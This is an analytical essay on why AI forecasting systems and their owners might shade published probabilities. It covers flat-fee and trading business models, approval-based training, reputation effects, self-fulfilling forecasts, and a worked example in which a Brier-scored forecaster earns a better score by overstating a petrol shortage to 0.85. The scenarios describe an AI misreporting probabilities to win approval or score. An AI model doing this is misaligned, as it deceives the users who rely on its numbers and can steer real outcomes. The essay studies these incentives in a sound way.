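AI forecasting companies earned money in two ways in 2026, by selling forecasts and by trading on them. Alexander paid FutureSearch $8 to forecast whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes, the system gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. FutureSearch's founder also says that its forecasts beat the stock market by 25%. Another company, Preseen, trades on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on real events, and its founder said that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million there in seven months. Alexander believes the founders' figures but grants that the stock market result could be luck.

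A company that charges a flat fee earns the same whatever the client does with the 7%. But it needs the client to come back, and a client who can't check the answer until 2040 can only judge whether it looks convincing. A trading company's income depends on market prices, which its published forecasts may move.

Bookmakers know their customers' habits from years of betting records. A company that answers private questions sees which customers return, but usually not what they do with the answers. A news site with millions of readers could learn much more, for instance by showing different numbers to different readers and counting the clicks.

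A company that only sells forecasts bets nothing on the event, so the prospect of losses hardly restrains it from shading a probability. Shading makes its forecasts somewhat less accurate, but clients will notice only if somebody checks the forecasts against outcomes.

The effect of competition is harder to judge. When Alexander asked Preseen's system the question about colds, it gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. A client can easily get a second opinion like this, and so could spot a company whose numbers were far out of line. But the comparison would miss any distortion that the rivals share, and they may share several if they build on the same few language models and want the same customers. And no one can bet against the 7% unless an exchange lists the question.

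The comparison's main weakness is that a betting line does not change the game, whereas a forecast of a bank run or a fuel shortage can also affect whether the event happens. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists trading among the promising uses of AI forecasters and self-fulfilling predictions among the problems to solve.

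The event channel creates a motive that no bookmaker has, because a forecaster can improve its accuracy score by influencing the outcome. In the petrol town, the honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Publishing 0.85 instead sends more drivers to the pumps and raises the chance of a shortage to 0.745. That forecast is about ten percentage points too high, but its expected score improves to 0.20 because the shortage has become easier to predict.

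### The model and its owner

A bookmaker is a single firm, but an AI forecast involves a model that produces a probability and a company that decides what to publish, and their incentives can differ. The model's incentives are whatever its training rewarded, which might be accuracy, users' approval or something nobody intended. The owner has customers and investors to please, and perhaps trades of its own to profit from. The owner can distort an undistorted forecast, and even an owner who publishes the model's output unchanged may pass on a distortion from training.

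Weather forecasting has long had a similar division between computers and the companies that publish their output. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared 14 months of rain forecasts from the American broadcaster's website with measurements from nearby weather stations. The 169,163 forecasts covered 42 places, from the same day to nine days ahead. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were reliable. But of the 4,930 times the website gave a same-day chance of 20%, it rained on only 5.5%.

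Staff rarely edited forecasts for more than six days ahead, so those were mostly unedited computer output, and they were poor. At nine days ahead, the website often gave a 60% chance of rain and hardly ever 50%, but whichever number it gave, rain followed between 12% and 32% of the time. Meteorologists did edit the forecasts for nearer days, making them much more accurate overall, but their edits also overstated low chances of rain.

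Bickel and Kim suspect that the editing software accidentally introduced the distortion after the model produced its forecast and before the public saw it. Meteorologists changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", instead of entering a probability directly. A program then made the smallest adjustment to the numbers that would fit the new description. The program counted any chance up to 29% as dry weather, and it seems to have treated all such chances as nearly equivalent.

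In a passage from *The Signal and the Noise* that Econlib quotes, Nate Silver writes that most commercial weather forecasts exaggerate the chance of rain, "probably deliberately so", and that the bias grows as forecasts become more consumer-facing. He says the government's National Weather Service forecasts are well calibrated.

### Users' approval

One possible motive is that people mind an unexpected soaking more than an unused umbrella. Suppose that a forecaster's reward counts errors on rainy days w times as heavily as errors on dry days. If the true chance of rain is q, the forecaster wants to minimise

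wq(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²,

and its best report is

r = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

If the weight w is 1, the best report is honest. A w of about 4.3 would turn a 5.5% chance into a 20% forecast, but it would also turn a 40% chance into a 74% forecast. The Weather Channel's 40% forecasts were reliable, so a general fear of complaints doesn't fit the whole record. The software could explain the record, and so could a narrower worry about days that viewers would otherwise expect to be dry.

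An AI forecaster could acquire such a weight from its users' ratings. Suppose a travel assistant tells people how likely they are to miss a connecting flight. Travellers who read "10%" and miss their flight leave angry reviews, while those who read "25%" and catch it barely remember the number. If a bad surprise loses three times as much approval as a good one gains, the assistant pleases users most by reporting 25% when the true chance is 10%. If the company tunes the assistant on its ratings, the numbers can drift upwards without anyone deciding to mislead travellers.

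Impatience can have the same effect as complaints. The question "Will the president resign before the end of the year?" can resolve "yes" on any day, but it can't resolve "no" until the year is over. A forecaster who prefers early rewards will therefore give extra weight to "yes". *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that such a forecaster does best by overstating the chance, even under a strictly proper scoring rule.

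Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect in records from Metaculus, which awards reputation points as soon as an answer is known. Their observational study compared 775 questions that had a fixed date for the answer with 798 that could be settled early, but only if the event happened. They compared each of 202 active forecasters with themselves across the two kinds of question, and reweighted the forecasts so that both kinds covered similar topics. For events that happened 70% of the time, the average forecast was about 70% when the date was fixed and 79% when the question could be settled early.

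Impatience would distort forecasts in this direction, but the size of the effect is surprising. By the formula above, a reward for a correct "yes" would have to count about 1.6 times as much as the same reward at the deadline, although the median forecast looked only 118 days ahead. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that they can't rule out mistaken beliefs, but they think this explanation unlikely because forecasts were too low when a question asked whether something would *not* happen, as expected if the incentive were the cause. But people who sincerely expect the world to change faster than it does would also make both errors. The study's evidence that the forecasts are distorted is therefore stronger than its evidence about the cause.

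A language model does not favor early results over later ones unless its training rewards them more. Its owner may have more reason to favor them, because a start-up that needs customers this year gains more from a dramatic forecast that comes true in March than from a cautious one that proves right in December.

### Reputation and publicity

Professional forecasters also want people to think well of them, which can pull their forecasts in either direction. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models forecasters who can't affect the outcome and don't care what investors do with the forecast, so only reputation or a prize can tempt them to shade it.

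Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, but one economist has private evidence that alone points to 4%. If the public and private evidence are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 3%. Clients who think she is honest will infer from the 3% that her private evidence pointed to 4%. But she expects growth to be 3%, so her evidence will probably look a little wrong. She would seem better informed if clients thought it had pointed to 3%, and she can make them think so by publishing 2.5%. Concern for her reputation therefore draws her towards the consensus.

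This works only while clients take her number at face value. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's equilibrium, clients expect it, and she can credibly tell them only whether her evidence points above or below the consensus. Her forecasts are then vaguer than honest ones but not biased towards 2%.

A contest has the opposite effect. Suppose a very large number of forecasters compete for a prize that goes to the closest forecast and is split if there is a tie. A forecast near 2% is then unattractive because many rivals will make similar ones. In the example, when every contestant reasons this way, the economist's best forecast is about 3.2%.

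AI companies that compete on public leaderboards face a similar temptation. Suppose 100 systems all put an event at 70%, and the press will report only the best Brier score. If one company publishes 95% instead, it has a 70% chance of taking first place alone. If it stays at 70%, it can only tie with the other 99. A prize for the best Brier score can therefore reward exaggeration, even though a forecaster gets its best expected Brier score by publishing the probability it believes. Ranking systems on hundreds of questions weakens the temptation, because the penalties for overconfidence then build up faster than a lucky streak can offset them.

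*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) tested whether economists whose pay depends most on publicity differ most from the consensus. It used 1,197 forecasts of the next year's US economic growth that 129 firms gave to a newsletter between 1976 and 1995. Forecasters at industrial corporations, which mainly use forecasts for their own planning, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.37 percentage points, compared with 0.82 for independent forecasters, who need publicity to find clients.

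The forecasters could have been more accurate by copying the consensus, whose typical error was 22% smaller than the average forecaster's. Only one of 38 firms with long records beat it. This makes a publicity motive plausible, but Laster and colleagues also found that a forecaster's type of employer explained only a tenth of the variation in how far forecasters were from the consensus. Independent forecasters may also use more unusual methods or have more confidence in their own judgement.

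Later studies of financial analysts disagree. Ottaviani and Sørensen read the evidence on company earnings as clearly showing that analysts exaggerate. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, call the wider evidence mixed, because one study of recommendations found signs that analysts follow the crowd. Laboratory experiments can vary the incentive directly. In one, reported in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people who wanted to appear well informed reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. This fits the theory that forecasters report less honestly when they share a strong expectation about the outcome.

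Election modellers can shade with less risk of exposure, because elections are rare. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, argue that incentives may influence how much uncertainty a modeller reports, because calibration is hard to check. A modeller who believes a candidate has a 90% chance might publish 75% to limit the embarrassment of an upset. Ten such presidential elections, which would take 40 years, might not reveal the shading. The favourites should win about nine, but they would win nine or more about a quarter of the time even if 75% were correct. AI forecasts of rare events, such as wars and financial crises, are equally hard to check.

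### Trading on one's own forecasts

Suppose a company's AI puts an event at 60%, while a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 50 cents. The company buys contracts, publishes the forecast and sells when the price reaches 60 cents, making 10 cents on each. If readers trust the AI so much that publishing 75% would push the price to 70 cents, the false forecast would double the company's profit. Before buying, the company could also gain by publishing 40%, which might lower the price to 45 cents. Either false forecast could be profitable even if it had no effect on the event.

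Ottaviani and Sørensen show that rational traders who know the rule by which a forecaster exaggerates can work back to the information behind the forecast. But a trading company's distortion would change direction with its holdings, which outsiders usually can't see, so traders would have no fixed rule to reverse.

A company that trades on its private forecasts has a reason to make them accurate, because it loses money when they are wrong. Large profits are therefore good evidence of skill, but not evidence that the company publishes the same numbers it trades on. It may make more money by publishing nothing until it has finished buying.

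A company that both publishes forecasts and trades has a conflict of interest, but that doesn't mean it has misled anyone. Researchers have measured distortions in forecasts of rain, economic growth and tournament questions, all made by people or weather software. These findings make the motives credible, but they don't show that any AI company has shaded its numbers.

### The owner's other interests

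Owners can also profit from what readers come to believe. Marinovic and colleagues give as examples managers who want investors to think well of their firm, governments that want voters to expect prosperity, and bank analysts whose optimistic forecasts about a company may win its business for the bank. An AI company might publish its model's forecast of how many accountants will use AI by 2030. A high number could persuade accounting firms to buy the company's AI product now, which would increase its revenue and help make the forecast come true.

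In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) argues that technology executives' alarming predictions about AI are bids for power and sales pitches, and that people who believe them help to make them true. She advises readers to ask who gains if a prediction is believed and what data it rests on. Both questions are also worth asking about an AI company's model. But her essay is about motives and does not test whether the predictions are wrong, and someone who gains from a forecast can still be right.

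Studies of economists give this motive mixed support. Laster and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Takatoshi Ito, which found that exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards outcomes that would benefit the forecaster's employer. They found little sign of this in their own data on economic growth forecasts, where the forecaster's industry explained less than 1% of the variation in whether forecasts were above or below the consensus. They point out that this is a weaker test, because a change in the exchange rate helps exporters and hurts importers, whereas their industry groups did not divide so clearly into firms that gain more or less from growth. An owner's interest is therefore most worrying when an outcome has clear winners and the owner is one of them.

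The owner may be able to mislead readers even if every published probability is honest. It can ask its model 20 questions about the future of its industry and publish only the five answers that help sales.

### Shading to make people careful

Some forecasters may overstate a danger to protect the public. Suppose leaving home ahead of a possible flood costs a household $500, and staying would cost it $10,000 if the flood came. Leaving is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 5%. A forecaster believes the chance is 3% but publishes 8%, because it thinks people take floods too lightly. Households that trust the number will spend $500 to avoid an expected loss of $300.

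Hoga and Lehmann object that caution doesn't require false numbers, since careful people can choose the safe course using an accurate estimate. A hospital that can't accept even a 1% chance of flooding would evacuate on an accurate forecast of 3%. They suspect that experts who overstate risks are more often protecting themselves, because a missed disaster damages a reputation more than a false alarm does. An AI company that fears lawsuits after a missed disaster would have the same reason to inflate its numbers, and it too could call this prudence.

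The argument for well-meant shading is stronger when a warning can prevent the event. Suppose the chance of a disease outbreak is 0.4 − 0.6r, where r is the published probability, because people get vaccinated when they are worried. The honest report is 0.25, since publishing it makes the chance 0.25. Publishing 0.5 would reduce the chance to 0.1, so the false forecast would prevent 15 outbreaks in 100 such cases. A forecaster that cared only about public health would prefer it to the honest report.

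The forecaster could not count on doing this repeatedly, however. If it warned of a 50% chance several times and an outbreak followed only one time in ten, people might start to discount its forecasts. If they came to respond half as strongly, the chance of an outbreak would be 0.4 − 0.3r, and the forecaster would have to publish 0.5 just to bring that chance down to 0.25. An honest report could achieve the same reduction when people still trusted the forecaster.

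## How much do published forecasts change what people do?

In the petrol town example, raising the published probability by ten percentage points raises the actual probability of the event by three. That figure is invented, and someone would have to measure the effect in a real town. If the effect is close to zero, the forecaster can do little to influence the event, and a proper scoring rule works almost as intended.

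A forecast affects an event by changing what people believe and then what they do. Suppose that raising the published probability of a fuel shortage by ten points raises drivers' own estimates by six points, that each of those six points leads another 1% of drivers to fill up, and that each extra 1% of drivers adds half a point to the actual probability of a shortage. The actual probability then rises by 6 × 1 × 0.5 = 3 points. Because the effects multiply, a forecast can change beliefs a great deal without changing the probability of the event. Most studies measure only beliefs or only behaviour, so they can't show how much that probability changes with each point added to the forecast.

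### Election forecasts and turnout

People may be more willing to vote when they think a race is close. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) argue that a forecast such as "an 87% chance of winning" makes a race look settled, which makes people less likely to vote. They ran one experiment on beliefs and another on behaviour.

In the experiment on beliefs, 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center panel read about an imaginary Senate race. Those told that their preferred candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5%. Others read what the researchers calculated to be the equivalent forecast, an 87% chance of winning, and expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. When asked for the candidate's chance of winning, though, this second group answered only 69.9% on average. Their stated probabilities had moved a little over half the way from 50% to the published 87%.

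The experiment on behaviour was a voting game with 1,171 participants. In each of five rounds, they joined one of two teams, gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it lost, and could pay $1 to vote for it. Before they decided, the researchers showed them a randomly chosen vote share and chance of winning. Participants voted less often the further the published chance was from 50%. Turnout was 3.4 percentage points lower when the chance was 20 points from 50% (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1) and 6.9 points lower when it was 40 points away. The published vote share had no detectable effect.

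Turnout in the game therefore fell by about 0.17 points for each point the forecast was away from 50%. This is not the slope of f, because the event being forecast is the election result, not turnout. Westwood and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on which team was ahead. If a forecast keeps equal numbers of people on each side at home, the favourite's chance of winning hardly changes.

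A forecast can change an election's result only if it discourages one side's voters more than the other's. Westwood and colleagues suspect that this happened in 2016, when forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance and the sites that published them had mostly left-leaning audiences. If 60% of each candidate's supporters would otherwise have voted, and the 3.4-point effect reached an extra tenth of Clinton's supporters, her margin would have fallen by about 0.3 points. She lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8, so an effect of that size could have changed the result in Michigan, but winning that state alone would not have made her president.

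Researchers disagree about whether the effect exists outside the laboratory. The statistician Andrew Gelman describes the dispute in a 2020 post, *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*. Nate Silver, whose forecasts were among those at issue, objected that readers of probabilities are underconfident, not overconfident. The 69.9% answer supports him. But the same readers expected a landslide, and the experiments don't show which of the two beliefs determines whether people vote.

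Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, agreed that probabilities make beliefs about the margin more extreme. But across four of their studies with 854 participants, the effect on voting intentions was not significant (p = 0.13). Westwood's side replied that it is easy to say you intend to vote. In their own survey, about 93% of people said they would, regardless of which forecast they had read, which leaves little room for an effect to show. Gelman considered Urminsky and Shen's estimate too noisy to settle the question and remained undecided.

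Urminsky also argued that people misread forecasts least when a race is close, which is when a few people not voting could change the result. That would limit the damage in most elections, but not when a forecaster is confident about a race that turns out to be close, as in 2016, when many forecasters put Clinton's chance of winning above 90%.

The field evidence is mixed too. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories in which turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after exit polls were published. But an exit poll nearly reveals the result, so it should discourage voters far more than a forecast does. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed people polls that made a race look close or not close. The polls changed their beliefs but not their turnout, and a much larger trial in 2014 also found little effect. Gerber and colleagues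 caution that the strength of this evidence depends on how far the polls moved beliefs. Their result is also compatible with the voting game, where only probabilities, not vote shares, made a detectable difference.

### Prediction-market odds

Voters now see probabilities more often because news organisations show the odds from prediction markets. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), CNN regularly shows Kalshi's odds on television, and the parent company of the *Wall Street Journal* has a deal to display Polymarket's.

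So far, the new evidence is about beliefs. *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters* (Lee, 2026) reports a survey in which market odds changed voters' views of which candidates are electable. In another survey, described in Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting*, more than a third of likely voters said they would have less confidence in an election whose result differed from the odds. Votebeat, which covers election administration, gives a possible example. Los Angeles County's top election official said people became suspicious of ordinary ballot counting after early returns in the June 2026 mayoral primary differed from market expectations. Odds can therefore harm confidence in elections even if they don't affect who wins.

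One worry is that published forecasts may affect voter turnout, but this effect has not yet been measured. Fortune (2026) raises the possibility that rich partisans could bid up their candidate's odds, leading voters on the other side to stay home. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates how biased bettors distort prices but leaves the effect of those prices on voting to future work.

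### When an AI predicts the reader's own choice

An AI system can also make a prediction about the person who receives it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested how this affects behaviour with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants can take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI has already predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. Participants don't know the prediction when they choose, but they know that their choice can't change what is in the box.

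Taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking Box B alone. But a person who thinks the AI can foresee the choice may reason that people who take only Box B will find $3 in it, while people who take both will find it empty. Naito and Shirado counted how many participants gave up the certain dollar:

| Study | Without AI prediction | With AI prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (N = 200) | 26.0% | 41.0% |
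| Study 2 (N = 601), no prior interaction | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| Study 2, with prior interaction | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| Study 3 (N = 303), imagined situations | 10.6% | 26.7% |

In Studies 1 and 2, the comparison groups played with a random device instead of the AI. With the two studies pooled, playing with the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% interval 2.45 to 4.70). Study 2 also tested a prior chat of eight exchanges with a GPT-4.1 bot instructed to make participants feel understood and predicted, but the chat made no significant difference.

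Study 3 replaced the boxes with imagined situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to hire you, based on a prediction of whether you will interview elsewhere. Declining another interview can't change the decision, but more people declined when they read about the prediction. Predictions by human experts had a somewhat stronger effect than the AI's, with 36.6% giving up the certain gain.

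Naito and Shirado estimate that participants lost 10.7% to 42.9% of what they could have earned. About 43% of those who faced the AI in Studies 1 and 2 gave up the dollar. If Box B is always full, that dollar is one of four on offer, so the group earns 10.7% less than if everyone had taken both boxes. If Box B is always empty, it is the only dollar on offer, so the group earns 42.9% less. But about 18% of people who faced the random device also gave up the dollar, so the AI accounts for only a little over half of the loss.

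Belief in the AI's accuracy doesn't fully explain the choice. Participants in Study 2 thought the AI would be right about 62% of the time, although nobody had told them anything about its record. If the AI is right with probability p, and a participant treats the choice as evidence of the prediction, Box B alone pays 3p on average and both boxes pay 1 + 3(1 − p). Box B alone is therefore better only if p is above two thirds. People who took one box also rated the AI's accuracy about the same as those who took both.

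Naito and Shirado think the groups differed in how closely they connected their own choice with the prediction. Some participants may have been confused, even though all had passed a comprehension check. A few explained that they took only one box because the AI would expect them to take both, although by that reasoning the box they took was empty.

Study 4 (N = 201) is the closest to a published forecast, because participants saw the AI's prediction after each of five rounds. For 100 participants, the AI always predicted "only Box B", and about half of them kept taking only that box. For the other 101, it always predicted "both", and the share taking only Box B fell from about half to 30.6%. The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. The increase came from the second group, where accuracy reached about 69%.

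In the last round, about 69% of people took both boxes when the AI kept predicting that they would, compared with about 51% when it kept predicting that they wouldn't. If we treat the two predictions as published probabilities of 1 and 0, a rough estimate of the slope is 0.18.

Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the prediction also determined what was in the box. People who keep finding Box B empty have a good reason to start taking the certain dollar, whatever they think of the AI. Study 4 had no group whose box was empty for some other reason, so it can't show whether people believed the prediction or just learned to expect an empty box. Learning explains less about the group whose Box B was full every time, since about half of them still gave up the certain dollar in the last round.

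### Forecasts that became targets or warnings

Most evidence that forecasts change large public events is historical, so nobody can see what would have happened without the forecast. Moore's law is the best-known example of a forecast that became a target. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he revised this to every two years.

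A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software, and each supplier wants its part ready when the others are. Moore's law, a widely known forecast, gave them a common date. From the 1990s the industry also published joint roadmaps of what each generation would require. A company that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had to keep to it too, and Moore came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

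Moore's forecast probably helped chip makers coordinate, but it could not have produced just any rate of progress. If he had predicted a doubling every month, engineers would have missed the target. Raising a forecast can therefore change the outcome a lot while the predicted rate is technically possible, but hardly at all beyond that point.

*Price as Focal Point* (2026) makes a similar argument about market odds, which give political donors a number they know other donors can also see. Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities might guide investment in the same way. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the influence of such forecasts on what they predict as one limitation of current methods.

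Epidemic forecasts can help prevent the outcomes they predict. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million Ebola cases by the following January, after correcting for unreported cases. The two countries had reported fewer than 20,000 by then. The warning seems to have prompted a large response that kept the forecast from coming true.

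But the estimate assumed that nobody would take further measures, so the low number of cases doesn't show that it was wrong. The gap between the estimate and the actual number of cases doesn't measure the estimate's influence either. The United States had announced a week before the estimate came out that it would send about 3,000 troops, and people in the affected areas were changing their behaviour because they could see the disease around them. The warning may have brought more help sooner, but we can't tell how much from the case counts.

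### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A forecast can also come true because it led people to do the wrong thing. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes medical models that predict whether a patient will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the predicted probability of death is high, the forecast can cause the death it predicted.

Suppose that 50% of a certain group of patients die within a year with treatment and 80% die without it, and that doctors stop treatment when the forecast chance of death is above 60%. A model trained at a hospital that never treated such patients forecasts an 80% chance of death, so the doctors stop treatment and 80% die. A forecast of 50% would also have been correct, because the doctors would have continued treatment. Both forecasts are fixed points, but the 80% forecast leads to 30 more deaths per 100 patients.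 Yet it has the better expected Brier score, 0.16 compared with 0.25.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows formally that a model can harm a group of patients and still, after a hospital adopts it, distinguish well between those who will die and those who will survive. It also shows that, in the setting it analyses, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its adoption has not changed outcomes, so it has not improved anyone's treatment.

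A useful model can look inaccurate for the same reason. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. If it gives a group a 40% chance of returning, and extra care then reduces the rate to 20%, its forecasts look far too high. A hospital that judged models only by their accuracy after adoption might discard this one and keep the model that led to deaths.

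### Performative power

The damage a forecaster can do depends partly on how many people it can influence. Hardt and co-authors (2022) proposed a measure of this, *performative power*, with large digital platforms in mind. For each person, compare what they do now with what they would do if the firm acted differently. Average the difference over the population, and then find the action for which this average is largest:

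performative power = max over actions a of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_a(u))].

Here z(u) is what person u does now, z_a(u) is what u would do under action a, and "dist" is whatever measure of difference suits the case.

In the petrol town, the distance is 1 if a driver's decision to fill up changes and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the share of drivers who fill up is 0.2 + 0.4r, where r is the published probability, and anyone who would fill up at one forecast would also fill up at a higher one. At the honest forecast of 0.7, 48% fill up. Publishing 1 would raise this to 60%, and publishing 0 would lower it to 20%. The larger change is 28 percentage points, so the forecaster's performative power is 0.28.

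This differs from the slope of f because it counts changes in either direction. A forecast that kept equal numbers of both parties' voters at home would show power over people without changing who wins. A forecaster therefore needs power over people to steer the outcome through its readers, but that power alone isn't enough.

Hardt and co-authors prove that a firm with little performative power gains little by trying to steer people, so it does about as well by predicting what they will do. In their model, competition and outside options reduce a firm's power. The number of competing websites may be a poor guide to an AI forecaster's power, since one model that supplies forecasts to many sites could have more power than any single site.

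### Why the slope is hard to estimate

A forecaster's record of forecasts and outcomes doesn't show how much the forecasts affected the outcomes. For example, drivers in one town might ignore the forecast, so that the chance of a shortage is always 70%, while in another town the chance is 0.49 + 0.3r, where r is the published probability. An honest forecaster publishes 70% in both towns, and shortages follow 70% of the time in both. The records look the same, even though raising the published probability by 10 percentage points would raise the chance of a shortage by 3 points in the second town and not at all in the first.

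Comparing many towns doesn't solve the problem, because forecasts are higher and shortages more common where deliveries are poor. The two would rise together even if nobody read the forecasts. The same problem arises with the odds that Joe Biden would withdraw from the 2024 presidential race. According to *Price as Focal Point*, they rose from about 19% before his debate with Donald Trump to roughly 50% the next day, while leading Democrats were losing confidence in him. The paper does not claim that the odds caused this loss of confidence, since both the bettors and the politicians had watched the debate.

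To estimate the slope, we need forecasts to change for a reason that doesn't also affect the event, such as a mistake by the forecaster. On election night in 2018, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives, because its model gave too much weight to partial counts. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that yields on US government bonds rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. The forecast seems to have changed traders' beliefs and behaviour, although traders could also see the partial counts and may have made the same mistake independently.

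Hardt and co-authors suggest using sudden changes in how a platform displays its content. Suppose the petrol forecaster's website adds a red banner to any forecast of at least 50%. Towns at 49% and 51% should have nearly the same deliveries, so if drivers buy much more petrol in the towns at 51%, the banner is the likely cause. This comparison measures only the banner's effect near the cut-off, and moving a forecast from 70% to 90% could have quite a different effect. A forecaster could learn more by withholding some forecasts at random and comparing what happens with and without them. Either estimate would go out of date if drivers came to trust the forecaster more.

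## Why can a score for accuracy reward a false report?

Suppose the petrol forecaster knows its response function and is rewarded only for its Brier score. Some developers already reward AI forecasters this way. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with each of five strictly proper scoring rules, including the Brier score, because such rules reward truthful reports. That reasoning was sound for their 7,076 training questions because the events were already over, but it fails when a forecast can still change the event. The petrol forecaster can then get a better expected score by publishing a number it knows is wrong.

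### Error and uncertainty

To allow for the forecast's influence, replace the fixed chance q in the earlier formula for the expected Brier score with f(r), the chance after publication:

expected Brier score = (r − f(r))² + f(r)(1 − f(r)).

The term (r − f(r))² is the *error*, the squared gap between the published probability and the event's chance after publication. An honest report has no error. The term f(r)(1 − f(r)) is the *uncertainty*, which remains even if the forecaster states the chance exactly. It is largest, at 0.25, when the event has a 50% chance, and it shrinks to zero as the event becomes certain to happen or certain not to.

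A weather forecaster can reduce only the error, because the uncertainty belongs to the weather. The petrol forecaster can reduce the uncertainty too, by frightening drivers until a shortage is nearly certain. With f(r) = 0.49 + 0.3r, its options look like this:

| Published probability | Actual chance | Error | Uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.670 | 0.005 | 0.221 | 0.226 |
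| 0.70 (honest) | 0.700 | 0.000 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 0.80 | 0.730 | 0.005 | 0.197 | 0.202 |
| 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 0.90 | 0.760 | 0.020 | 0.182 | 0.202 |
| 1.00 | 0.790 | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.210 |

The report with the best expected score is 0.85, which overstates the probability of a shortage by 10.5 percentage points. Even a forecaster that declares a shortage certain, and is wrong in 21 towns out of 100, has the same expected score as an honest one.

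Misreporting can improve a forecaster's score because small errors barely worsen it. MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that the Brier score is flat near the truth, so a forecast ten percentage points off loses only 0.01 on average. If the petrol forecaster moves from 0.70 to 0.71, the error rises by about 0.00005 while the uncertainty falls by about 0.0012, roughly 25 times as much. But the error grows with the square of the distance from 0.70. By 0.85, a further small increase raises the error as much as it lowers the uncertainty.

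We can also think of a forecast as a bet. A forecaster that publishes 0.85 scores 0.02 if the stations run dry and 0.72 if they don't, so it has a stake of 0.70 in the shortage. At 0.70 the two scores are 0.09 and 0.49, and the stake is 0.40. Any forecaster that puts an event above 50% gets a better Brier score if it happens. This does no harm if the forecaster can't affect the event, but the petrol forecaster can affect it by raising its forecast.

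Researchers call 0.85 the *performatively optimal* report because it has the best expected score once the forecaster counts how its report changes the outcome. A report is *performatively stable* if no other report would score better in expectation with the chance held at the level the report brings about. The report of 0.70 is stable, but 0.85 is not, because it leads to a chance of 0.745, and if the chance stayed there, the best report would be 0.745. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under a strictly proper rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points, where the report equals the chance it brings about. The incentive to misreport therefore applies to a forecaster that looks for the optimal report, and whether training produces such a forecaster is a separate question.

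If it does, the town has 4.5 more shortages in every 100 such weeks, while the forecaster's score improves by only 0.009. Luck easily hides a difference of that size. By MacKay's calculation, a forecaster who is ten percentage points off on every question still has a 16% chance of beating a perfectly informed rival over 100 questions. An evaluator comparing an honest petrol forecaster with one that always publishes 0.85 would need results from about 6,000 towns for each before the expected difference in their scores reached two standard errors. A forecaster is therefore much more likely to discover the advantage by reasoning about its readers than by watching its own scores. Because the score changes so little as the published probability changes, a tiny reward can also be enough to encourage a large misstatement.

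### How far the best report moves

The same calculation works for any response that follows a straight line. Write r* for the fixed point and a for the slope, so that f(r) = r* + a(r − r*), and let d be the distance r − r* between the published probability and the honest one. The error is then (1 − a)²d², and the uncertainty is r*(1 − r*) − a(2r* − 1)d − a²d². Adding them gives

expected Brier score = r*(1 − r*) − a(2r* − 1)d + (1 − 2a)d².

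The term r*(1 − r*) is the honest forecaster's score. If a is below one half, the d² term is positive and the score traces a U-shaped curve as d changes. Its lowest point is at

d = a(2r* − 1) / (2(1 − 2a)).

In the petrol town this is 0.3 × 0.4 / (2 × 0.4) = 0.15, which raises the report from 0.70 to 0.85. If the formula gives a report above 1 or below 0, the best available report is 1 or 0 respectively.

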